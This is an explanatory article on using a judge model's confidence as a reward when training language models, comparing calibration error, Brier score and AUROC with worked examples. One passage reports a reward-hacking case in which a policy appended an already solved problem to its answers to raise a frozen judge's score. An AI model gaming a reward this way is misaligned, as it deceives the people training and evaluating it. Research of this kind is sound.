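# Calibration versus discrimination when a model's confidence is used as a reward

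## How a model's confidence becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own answers. The model writes an answer to a question, a scoring rule gives the answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The model being trained is called the policy. In mathematics, the scoring rule can be as simple as giving 1 if the policy's final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. In programming, the reward can depend on whether the policy's code passes a set of tests.

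Checkers like these need somebody to write the reference answer or the tests first. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, describe reference answers as labor-intensive, most of all in specialized fields where expertise is scarce. Plenty of tasks have no reference answer at all: a proof in ordinary prose, say, or a half-right solution that deserves some credit. (Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception, because software can check them in seconds, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, point out.)

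Instead of checking an answer against a reference, one can ask a model, called the judge, for the probability that the answer is correct, and use that confidence as the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics, using a judge with about 27 billion parameters to train a policy with 1.7 billion. The judge never saw a reference answer. After 100 training steps, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. It reached 76.9% with rewards based on the reference answers and 72.8% with coin-flip rewards. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the near-tie with the reference answers is only approximate, but the lead over coin flips is well outside the noise of the evaluation.

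### Four ways to read a confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model's confidence can come from the text it writes or from these probabilities.

The obvious way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows each answer with a message that begins "Provide the probability that your guess is correct", and a short program extracts the number from the reply. The analysis excludes replies without a usable number.

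A second method asks whether the answer is true or false and looks at the probabilities of the two words at the point where the reply begins. The same paper computes

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

If "True" has probability 0.56 and "False" 0.14, with the remaining 0.30 spread over other tokens, the confidence is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge uses a similar method. It is asked "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?", with the options "correct" and "incorrect", and an extra output layer trained to choose among options supplies the probabilities. Because these probabilities shift with the order of the options, the judge answers once in each order and the two results are averaged. A two-parameter correction, fitted beforehand on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then brings the average closer to observed frequencies. The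 judge needs little compute because it generates no text.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, measure a model's confidence by averaging the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its final answer. A final answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 gets a confidence of 0.8. They deliberately leave the tokens of the reasoning out of the average, using them only as context, because many of them have little to do with whether the solution is right.

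In their comparison of methods, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem, and each method selected the solution it scored highest. Selecting by the final-answer tokens gave 72.2% accuracy, against 67.4% for the probability of "Yes" or "No" and 64.0% for a judge that gave whole-number scores of up to five. The judge tended to give high scores and could not distinguish solutions with equal scores. When the scores served only as weights in a vote among the 16 solutions, the methods nearly tied, at 78.2% to 79.2%, and an unweighted vote also got 78.2%. On a harder test, with one correct solution among nine wrong ones, the final-answer tokens identified the correct one 27.1% of the time. Chance is 10%, so the score is informative, but most selections were still wrong.

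Du and colleagues used this confidence to select training examples, not directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, despite the paper's title. They sampled 30 solutions per question, used reference answers to sort them into correct and incorrect, and kept the correct-incorrect pairs whose confidences differed most. They then trained the model on those pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from examples of a better and a worse answer. MATH500 accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.0% after one round and fell to 71.4% after a second, while the model's success at spotting the correct solution among ten kept rising, to 38.7%. Because the procedure uses the reference answers that confidence is supposed to replace, these results are at best indirect evidence for using confidence as a reward.

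The last method rewards the policy's certainty over everything it writes. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure named self-certainty, which is how far the model's probabilities at each token lie from an even spread over the vocabulary, averaged over the answer. Formally, it is the mean of KL(U ‖ p), where U is the even spread, p is the model's distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With a toy vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. Self-certainty is a confidence only in a loose sense, because the scale has no upper end and a score can't be read as how often the answer is right. Other researchers reward a low spread of probabilities (entropy), a high probability for the whole text, or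 agreement among several sampled answers. *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field into those three families.

These readings are not interchangeable, and even a single one can change a lot with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and varied only the text before each answer. The answer's tokens had an average probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too, and the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.57 to 0.76. A model's confidence therefore depends on the prompt and the formula used to compute it, as well as on the model.

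### A stronger judge and the policy's own confidence

Any of these numbers can come from the policy itself or from a separate model, and the choice matters more than the formula does. A policy that scores itself has no outside information. He and colleagues show what follows, using the simplest case, in which an answer earns 1 if it matches the most frequent answer among the policy's own samples. Training balances this reward against a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current policy. If the most frequent answer has probability p, the best policy under that objective gives it

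p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1 and p = 0.4, the new value is 0.64, and further rounds give 0.83 and 0.93. A single gradient step moves p in the same direction, but not as far. Because the formula doesn't include correctness, training raises the probability of whichever answer the policy already favored, which helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. He et al. then trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a different self-confidence reward. In 22 of them, training strengthened the top answer without changing whether it was correct.

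Self-confidence can still raise accuracy, since the answers a capable model is most confident in are often right. Zhao and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500 with self-certainty as the only reward, close to the 63.6% it reached with rewards based on reference answers. But when He and colleagues compared five self-confidence rewards, performance rose and then fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. On code, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the policy trained on self-certainty had dropped to 9.3% on a standard benchmark by step 200, whereas training on real test results had reached 15.4% by step 100. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the decline to a loop in which wrong majority answers earn reward, become more common, and win the next vote more easily. Removing those wrong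 answers from training stabilized it.

Models are also biased towards their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer when it appears as the model's own earlier reply with its confidence when the answer appears in the user's message, and finds that the model is overconfident in its own replies.

A stronger judge can supply information that the policy lacks. Across eight open models, Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between how well a model solves mathematics problems and how well its confidence distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. Their 32-billion-parameter judge slightly beat the 72-billion one, but the overall correlation supports the common practice of having a large model score a small one. However, scoring took 146 of the 340 seconds in each of Agnihotri and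 Kapoor's training steps, and they concede that much of their gain may come from using a strong judge to train a weak policy. This practice is also unavailable for the strongest model, since no stronger judge exists.

A policy can also learn to exploit a separate judge that stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they scored answers with a frozen copy of the original model. Around step 100, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the score but ruined accuracy. A scorer that changed along with the policy did not have this problem in their runs. The frozen copy was no stronger than the initial policy, so the result is evidence about frozen judges more than about strong ones.

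### One training step

Most of these experiments train with the same algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. In each training step, GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate. Agnihotri and Kapoor use groups of 8, and *DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64.

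For example, in a group of four answers, A and B are correct and C and D are wrong, but the algorithm receives only the judge's confidence in each. The rewards are 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and their mean is 0.6. Subtracting the mean gives each answer's advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, here 0.224.

| Answer | Correct? | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
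|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | yes | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| C | no | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| D | no | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The parameters θ then change by

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

in the form that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give for the core of the update. G is the number of answers, Aᵢ the advantage of answer yᵢ, π(yᵢ | x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer for question x, and η the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make answer yᵢ more likely. A positive advantage moves them that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and every token in an answer carries the same advantage. The full algorithm adds a limit on how much one step can gain from changing a token's probability, and a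 penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the policy could give only these four answers, each with probability 25% and each with its own adjustable parameter (a logit, which a softmax turns into a probability). With η = 1 and the undivided advantages, one step changes the probabilities to 26.9%, 24.3%, 25.6% and 23.2%. The combined probability of the correct answers rises from 50% to about 51%. But B becomes less likely although it is correct, because its 0.5 is below the group average, and C becomes more likely although it is wrong.

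Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and only one answer in a group of eight is correct. That answer's advantage is 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it. If four of the eight are correct, each correct answer's advantage is 0.5 without the division and 1 with it. Dividing therefore gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias and drops the division, as do Agnihotri and Kapoor. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dropping it puts less weight on hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones the policy can learn from.

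### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct, so that 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. It discriminates when correct answers get higher values than incorrect ones, regardless of the scale of the values.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast, but they are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster who announces 2% before every wet day and 1% before every dry day is badly calibrated, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can tell which days will be wet. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't rank judges by calibration error because a judge that always gives the overall share of correct answers as its confidence has an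 error of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Half the answers in the group of four are correct. A judge that gave all four a confidence of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on that question, but every advantage would be zero. This raises the questions of how much calibration matters in a reward and which measurement of a judge predicts whether the policy will learn anything from the judge's confidence.

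## What calibration error, resolution and AUROC measure

Suppose the policy writes 100 answers to one question and 60 are correct. Three judges score the answers. Judge A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Judge B gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are correct. Judge C splits the answers into the same two halves as Judge B, but gives 0.99 to the first half and 0.8 to the second.

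Judge A is useless as a reward because equal scores make every advantage zero. Judges B and C both give higher scores to the half of the answers that is 90% correct than to the half that is 30% correct. If the training algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, B and C produce the same update, with an advantage of +1 for each answer in the better half and −1 for each answer in the worse half. Without the division, Judge C's advantages are smaller than Judge B's (±0.095 against ±0.3) but have the same signs. A metric for choosing a reward should place both well above Judge A.

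### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|.

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc(m) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(m) is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice.

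All of Judge A's answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Judge B's ECE is also 0, because 90% of the answers it gives 0.9 confidence are correct, as are 30% of those it gives 0.3. Judge C's ECE is 0.5·|0.90 − 0.99| + 0.5·|0.30 − 0.80| = 0.295, so it is very poorly calibrated.

The judge that gives the policy nothing to learn from therefore gets a perfect score on calibration error, which is why Agnihotri and Kapoor object to ranking judges by this metric. A judge that could train the policy gets a poor score.

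Training can even aim for something close to Judge A. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state two confidences, one before it starts reasoning and one after it has answered. The target for the early confidence is the share of correct answers among those sampled for the question, since the model has no answer to assess yet. A model that met this target exactly would give every answer to a question the same early confidence. That number helps someone decide whether to trust the model with the question, but not which of its answers to choose. The target for the late confidence is whether the particular answer is correct.

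ECE also depends on the bins. A reversed Judge B would give 0.3 to the half with 45 correct answers and 0.9 to the half with 15. With ten bins its ECE is 0.6. With a single bin its ECE is 0, because the average confidence and the overall accuracy are both 0.6. Wide bins hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Narrow bins hold few answers, so confidence and accuracy can differ substantially by chance. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives ten independent answers a confidence of 0.6, the share of correct answers will still differ from 0.6 by about 0.12 on average. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice of bins by using SmoothECE, a variant that smooths over neighboring confidences.

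### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Lower is better. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, a judge that reports p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. A judge therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper.

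Judge A's 60 correct answers each contribute (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and its 40 wrong answers each contribute 0.6² = 0.36, so its Brier score, the average, is 0.24. Judge B scores 0.15 and Judge C scores 0.279. Unlike ECE, the Brier score separates B from A, but it also ranks A ahead of C.

To see why, it helps to take the score apart. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

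Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Suppose the judge uses K distinct confidence levels. Level k has the value Pₖ and contains nₖ answers, a share aₖ of which is correct. The share of correct answers overall is a. Then

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (aₖ − Pₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a).

Reliability is a calibration error like ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of taking their absolute values. Despite the name, a high value is bad. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level is from the overall accuracy, and a high value is good. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which no judge can change because it depends only on the fraction of answers that are correct.

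*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) briefly sets out a two-step derivation of Murphy's formula. The first step is to write the average squared error of the answers at one confidence level as (Pₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ), the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus the variance of the outcomes at that level. The second step is to average both terms over the levels. The average squared gap is the reliability. By the law of total variance, the variance of all the outcomes, a(1 − a), equals the average variance within levels plus the variance of aₖ between levels. The total variance is the uncertainty and the variance between levels is the resolution, so the average variance within levels is uncertainty minus resolution. Adding this to the reliability gives Murphy's formula.

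*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) explains reliability, resolution and uncertainty using the Brier scores of three forecasts: the original one, a recalibrated one that replaces each confidence with the accuracy at that level, and a constant one that always gives the overall accuracy. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the constant score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the constant score. If Judge C is the original forecast, Judge B is the recalibrated one and Judge A is the constant one. Judge C's reliability is therefore 0.279 − 0.15 = 0.129, its resolution is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09, and its uncertainty is 0.24.

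Judge C scores worse than Judge A because its reliability term (0.129) is larger than its resolution (0.09). *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, which is the same as beating the constant forecast. That standard is sensible for anyone who treats the numbers as probabilities, since a person who relies on answers marked 0.80 will be badly misled if only 30% of them are right. But a training algorithm that subtracts the group average uses only the differences between the numbers, and Judge C's differences are informative.

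Resolution can also be misleading when a judge's confidence comes from token probabilities, because the same value may never occur twice. Each level then holds one answer, aₖ is always 0 or 1, and resolution reaches its maximum (0.24 in the example) even if the confidences are random numbers. The usual remedy is to group the confidences into bins, but then Murphy's three terms no longer add up to the Brier score.

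*Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) corrects Murphy's sum by adding the variance of the confidences within bins and subtracting twice their covariance with the outcomes. If all of Judge B's answers go into a single bin, Murphy's terms sum to 0.24 instead of 0.15. Adding 0.09 for the variance and subtracting 0.18 for the covariance term brings the total back to 0.15. Siegert explains that binning replaces each forecast with the average of its bin, which in this case gives Judge B the same confidences as Judge A.

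Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea surface temperatures, which had a Brier score of 0.19. With few bins, the sum of the three terms was up to 25% too high. They suggest adding the two extra terms to the resolution to make it less sensitive to bin width.

### AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

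AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ · P(p⁺ = p⁻),

where p⁺ is the confidence in the correct answer and p⁻ the confidence in the incorrect one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares it to a bet. Someone draws one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bets that the correct one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that the correct answer always comes out ahead.

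With 60 correct and 40 incorrect answers, there are 2,400 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Under Judge B, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs and the lower confidence in 15 × 5 = 75. The remaining 750 pairs are ties, which each count as half, so AUROC is (1,575 + 375)/2,400 = 0.8125. Judge C sorts the answers the same way and gets the same value, while Judge A ties every pair and gets 0.5.

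AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To plot a point on the curve, one accepts every answer whose confidence reaches some threshold, then plots the share of correct answers accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of incorrect answers accepted (the false positive rate), as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sets out. Moving the threshold from high to low traces the whole curve. For Judge B, a threshold of 0.9 accepts 45 of the 60 correct answers and 5 of the 40 incorrect ones, which gives a point with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.125. The area under the straight lines from the bottom left corner to this point and on to the top right corner is 0.8125, the same number as before.

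| Judge | Confidences | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.8125 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.295 | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.279 | 0.8125 |

ECE ranks judges A and B equally and C last. The Brier score ranks B first, then A, then C. Only resolution and AUROC rank both informative judges, B and C, above the useless one, A.

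One weakness of AUROC is its sensitivity to ties. Nearly a third of Judge B's pairs are ties, which pull its AUROC towards 0.5. A judge that split the answers into the same two halves but also ranked them within each half could score anywhere from 0.656 to 0.969, depending on that ranking. The score also depends on how ties are counted. The formula in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts only strict wins, so taken literally it would give Judge A a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

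Ties are common when the confidence is a share of votes. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, sampled several answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most frequent answer as the confidence. With two samples, this share is either 0.5 or 1. On mathematics, its AUROC rose from 0.706 with two samples to 0.794 with eight. Some of that gain probably comes from fewer ties, although eight samples also give a less noisy estimate than two. Averaging the share with a confidence the model states in words raised the two-sample AUROC to 0.842.

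AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between confidences. If Judge C's lower confidence were 0.989 instead of 0.80, its AUROC would still be 0.8125, but its undivided advantages would shrink from ±0.095 to ±0.0005. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* criticizes AUROC for a related property. A model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same score, so AUROC doesn't measure whether the confidences match how often the model is right. This objection is fair if people will read the confidences, but uniform inflation is harmless in a reward because it raises the group average by the same amount and leaves every advantage unchanged.

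### Where resolution and AUROC part ways

Resolution and AUROC agree about the three judges, but one difference between them is that AUROC depends on the direction of the scores and resolution does not. The reversed Judge B gives 0.3 to the good half and 0.9 to the bad half. Its resolution is 0.09, the same as Judge B's, because accuracy varies just as much between its two levels, but its AUROC is 0.1875. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier whose every prediction is the opposite of the truth, which has the highest possible resolution. Training on such a judge would teach the policy to give wrong answers. The reliability term reveals the problem, since it is 1, the worst possible value, but resolution alone does not.

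Resolution also depends on the base rate, the overall share of correct answers. It can't exceed the uncertainty a(1 − a), which is 0.24 when 60% of the answers are correct and 0.09 when 90% are. Suppose that on an easier question, where 360 of 400 answers are correct, Judge B still gives its higher confidence to 75% of the correct answers and 12.5% of the incorrect ones. The higher level then has 275 answers, 98% of them correct, and the lower level has 125, 72% of them correct. Resolution falls from 0.09 to 0.015, while AUROC stays at 0.8125. A judge's resolution can therefore drop during training just because the policy has improved, and two judges' resolutions should be compared only on the same answers.

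Even at a fixed base rate, judges with the same AUROC can differ in resolution. Suppose another judge gives low confidence to 25 of the 100 answers, all of them wrong, and high confidence to the other 75, of which 60 are correct. Its AUROC is again 0.8125, but its resolution is 0.12, a third higher than Judge B's. Resolution squares the distance between each confidence level's accuracy and the average accuracy, so a group of answers that are all wrong raises it substantially. AUROC depends only on how the judge orders the answers within each pair of one correct and one wrong answer.

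### What rescaling changes

A strictly increasing rescaling can change the confidences' values but preserves their order, including ties. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it stays the same, but ECE can change a lot because it depends on their values.

Platt scaling is a standard example. It converts each confidence p to log-odds, applies a straight line and converts the result back to a probability:

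p′ = σ(α · log(p/(1 − p)) + β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting α and β requires answers whose correctness is known. With α = 0.95 and β = −2.16, Judge C's confidences of 0.99 and 0.80 become 0.90 and 0.30, the same as Judge B's. Its ECE falls from 0.295 to 0 and its Brier score from 0.279 to 0.15, while its AUROC and resolution do not change. No such formula can improve Judge A's discrimination, because equal confidences remain equal under any rescaling. Miscalibration is thus often easy to correct with some labelled answers, while correcting poor discrimination requires new information about the answers.

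Temperature scaling is the special case with β = 0 and α = 1/T, where T is the temperature. It can move confidences towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it couldn't turn Judge C's 0.80 into 0.30.

The rule has a few exceptions. If the fitted α is negative, Platt scaling reverses the order of the confidences, and AUROC becomes one minus its old value. Isotonic regression, another common correction, can create ties by merging neighboring confidence levels. And when a model chooses among three or more options, temperature scaling can change which of two answers has the higher confidence. For example, if one answer's options have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another's have 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, halving the temperature leaves the first answer's top probability at 0.5 and raises the second's from 0.48 to 0.63. This can't happen with a judge that only chooses between "correct" and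 "incorrect".

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) came close to testing the effect of rescaling alone in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and measured how often the answers agreed. They then fine-tuned one version of the model to state this agreement as its confidence, and another to state the accuracy they had observed at each level of agreement. If accuracy rises with agreement, the second target is an increasing rescaling of the first. Training on accuracy instead of agreement lowered ECE by 0.27 on average and changed AUROC by −0.01, within the margin of error. On grade-school mathematics problems, ECE was 0.04 with the accuracy target and 0.37 with the agreement target, while AUROC was 0.76 and 0.79 respectively.

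However, the training update can change even when the AUROC doesn't. In the earlier group of four, the correct answers had rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. The AUROC within the group is 0.75, since the correct answer has the higher reward in three of the four pairs. Raising every reward to the fourth power preserves the order and therefore the AUROC. But the reward of 0.7 becomes 0.240, slightly below the new average of 0.242. That wrong answer's advantage falls from +0.1 to just under zero, so training would no longer make it more likely.

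### When the best-calibrated method is not the best discriminator

Judges A and C are invented, but the metrics also give conflicting results for real confidence methods. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five such methods on a guessing game. One model has learned a secret word, which it hints at but never writes. A second model, the activation oracle, reads the first model's internal activations and tries to name the word. There are 20 possible words, and the paper used 6,000 samples per method for each oracle.

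Three of the methods reported for the oracle built on Gemma-3-27B rate its freely written answers, and all three have the same accuracy. One uses the probability of the answer's tokens, another asks the oracle how confident it is and takes the probability of the label "very high", and the third has the oracle write a number from 0 to 100. Forced choice instead scores all 20 words and picks the most likely one.

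| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.433 | 0.151 | 0.905 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.433 | 0.088 | 0.813 |
| Written number | 0.433 | 0.562 | 0.531 |
| Forced choice | 0.550 | 0.131 | 0.959 |

The label "very high" gives the best ECE in the table, but the token probabilities discriminate much better. Both methods have the same accuracy, so better answers can't explain the gap. Forced choice has the highest AUROC.

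The contrast is starker on the smaller Gemma-2-9B oracle. Its token probabilities have an excellent ECE of 0.037 but an AUROC of only 0.666, while forced choice has a worse ECE of 0.090 but an AUROC of 0.922. This comparison is less controlled, because forced choice also changes the answers and raises accuracy from 22% to 59%.

The same oracle wrote "100" as its confidence on essentially every sample. Its AUROC was 0.500 and its ECE was 0.783, the share of its answers that were wrong. If it had written "22" every time, its ECE would have been close to zero, but its AUROC would not have improved. When Torrielli and colleagues fitted corrections such as Platt scaling on half of the data, nearly every method reached a low ECE. They conclude that AUROC is what distinguishes the methods once labelled data are available.

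A much larger comparison gives weaker evidence. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six models, on subjects such as medicine, law, finance and mathematics, and tested more than ten ways of predicting whether the final answer was correct. A text classifier that reads the whole trace had the best AUROC, 0.672, with an ECE of 0.160. A version with an extra layer for the structure of the reasoning had the best ECE, 0.148, with an AUROC of 0.670. A third method had the best Brier score, but its ECE ranked seventh of the ten listed.

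Khanmohammadi and colleagues call this a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration. That seems too strong for a difference of 0.002 in AUROC, when the scores vary by 0.03 or more between models. Their tuning procedure may have narrowed the differences, though, because it selected settings by a weighted sum of AUROC and calibration. In preliminary runs that tuned for AUROC alone, calibration was often very poor.

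A change to a model can also improve one metric while worsening the other. Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on three datasets that did not include TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model's AUROC on TruthfulQA improved from 0.67 to 0.73, but its ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. Both metrics improved on medical and legal questions.

These benchmarks pool answers to many different questions, so a confidence can score well on them and still be useless as a reward. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.844 for a confidence that the model computes from the question alone, before it writes an answer. That confidence is the same for every answer to a given question, so using it as a reward would not favor correct answers over incorrect ones.

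## Why only differences between answers to the same question count

GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question, so anything the judge adds to all of them cancels. Suppose the judge's confidence in answer i is b + dᵢ, where b depends only on the question and dᵢ depends on the answer. If the dᵢ in the group average d̄, the average reward is b + d̄ and the advantage is

Aᵢ = (b + dᵢ) − (b + d̄) = dᵢ − d̄.

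The earlier group of four had rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. If the judge subtracts 0.3 from each reward, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the advantages are still +0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.3. The standard deviation is still 0.224, so the advantages also stay the same after dividing by it. The amount b can vary from question to question. A judge could add 0.5 to the reward of every answer on easy questions and nothing on hard ones, and the policy would get the same updates as it would without the additions.

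As with Judge A, a group with equal scores produces no update. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, this happens whenever a group is entirely right or entirely wrong. A judge's confidence scores are rarely exactly equal, so a group of wrong answers can still produce an update. Suppose four wrong answers get 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the policy gets a full-sized update towards one wrong answer and away from another.

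The simplest training algorithms don't subtract an average. They multiply each answer's reward directly by the gradient ∇ log π(y | x), and there the amount b cancels only on average. The proof takes one line. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and since ∇π = π ∇ log π,

0 = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[∇ log π(y | x)].

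Multiplying by b still gives zero. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its tutorial on policy optimization, calls this the Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma. So adding to or subtracting from the reward any amount that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the expected update unchanged.

In any actual sample, though, the b terms don't add up to exactly zero, so they contribute noise. Suppose a single logit controls whether the policy gives the right answer, and the probability of that is 50%. The gradient is then +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. If the judge gives right answers 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, each right answer contributes 0.475 to the update and each wrong one contributes −0.425. The average contribution is 0.025, but each individual contribution is 0.45 away from it. It would take 324 answers to shrink the noise in the average to the size of the signal. Subtracting the expected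 reward of 0.9 first gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for a right answer and −0.05 × −0.5 = 0.025 for a wrong one, so in this case the noise vanishes completely. (A real group has to estimate the expected reward from a few answers, so some noise remains.)

### Easy questions and hard questions

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a confidence score that looks excellent but doesn't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A model answers half of the questions in a dataset correctly 95% of the time and the other half correctly 5% of the time. A judge, here called Judge D, assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to the easy questions and 0.05 to every answer to the hard ones.

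Judge D is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. Half of all answers are correct, so the resolution is (0.95 − 0.5)² = 0.2025, out of a possible 0.25. The AUROC is the probability that a correct answer drawn from the whole dataset has higher confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counting half. The correct answer has a 95% chance of coming from an easy question, and the incorrect one has a 95% chance of coming from a hard question. The correct answer therefore has higher confidence in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pairs. Another 9.5% are ties, so the AUROC is 0.95.

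These scores are excellent, but all the answers in each group get the same reward, so the training signal is zero. AUROC is no more reliable than ECE here. It looked like the better metric for the three judges in the previous section because all their answers were to one question. When AUROC is pooled over many questions, a judge can also raise its score by telling easy questions from hard ones.

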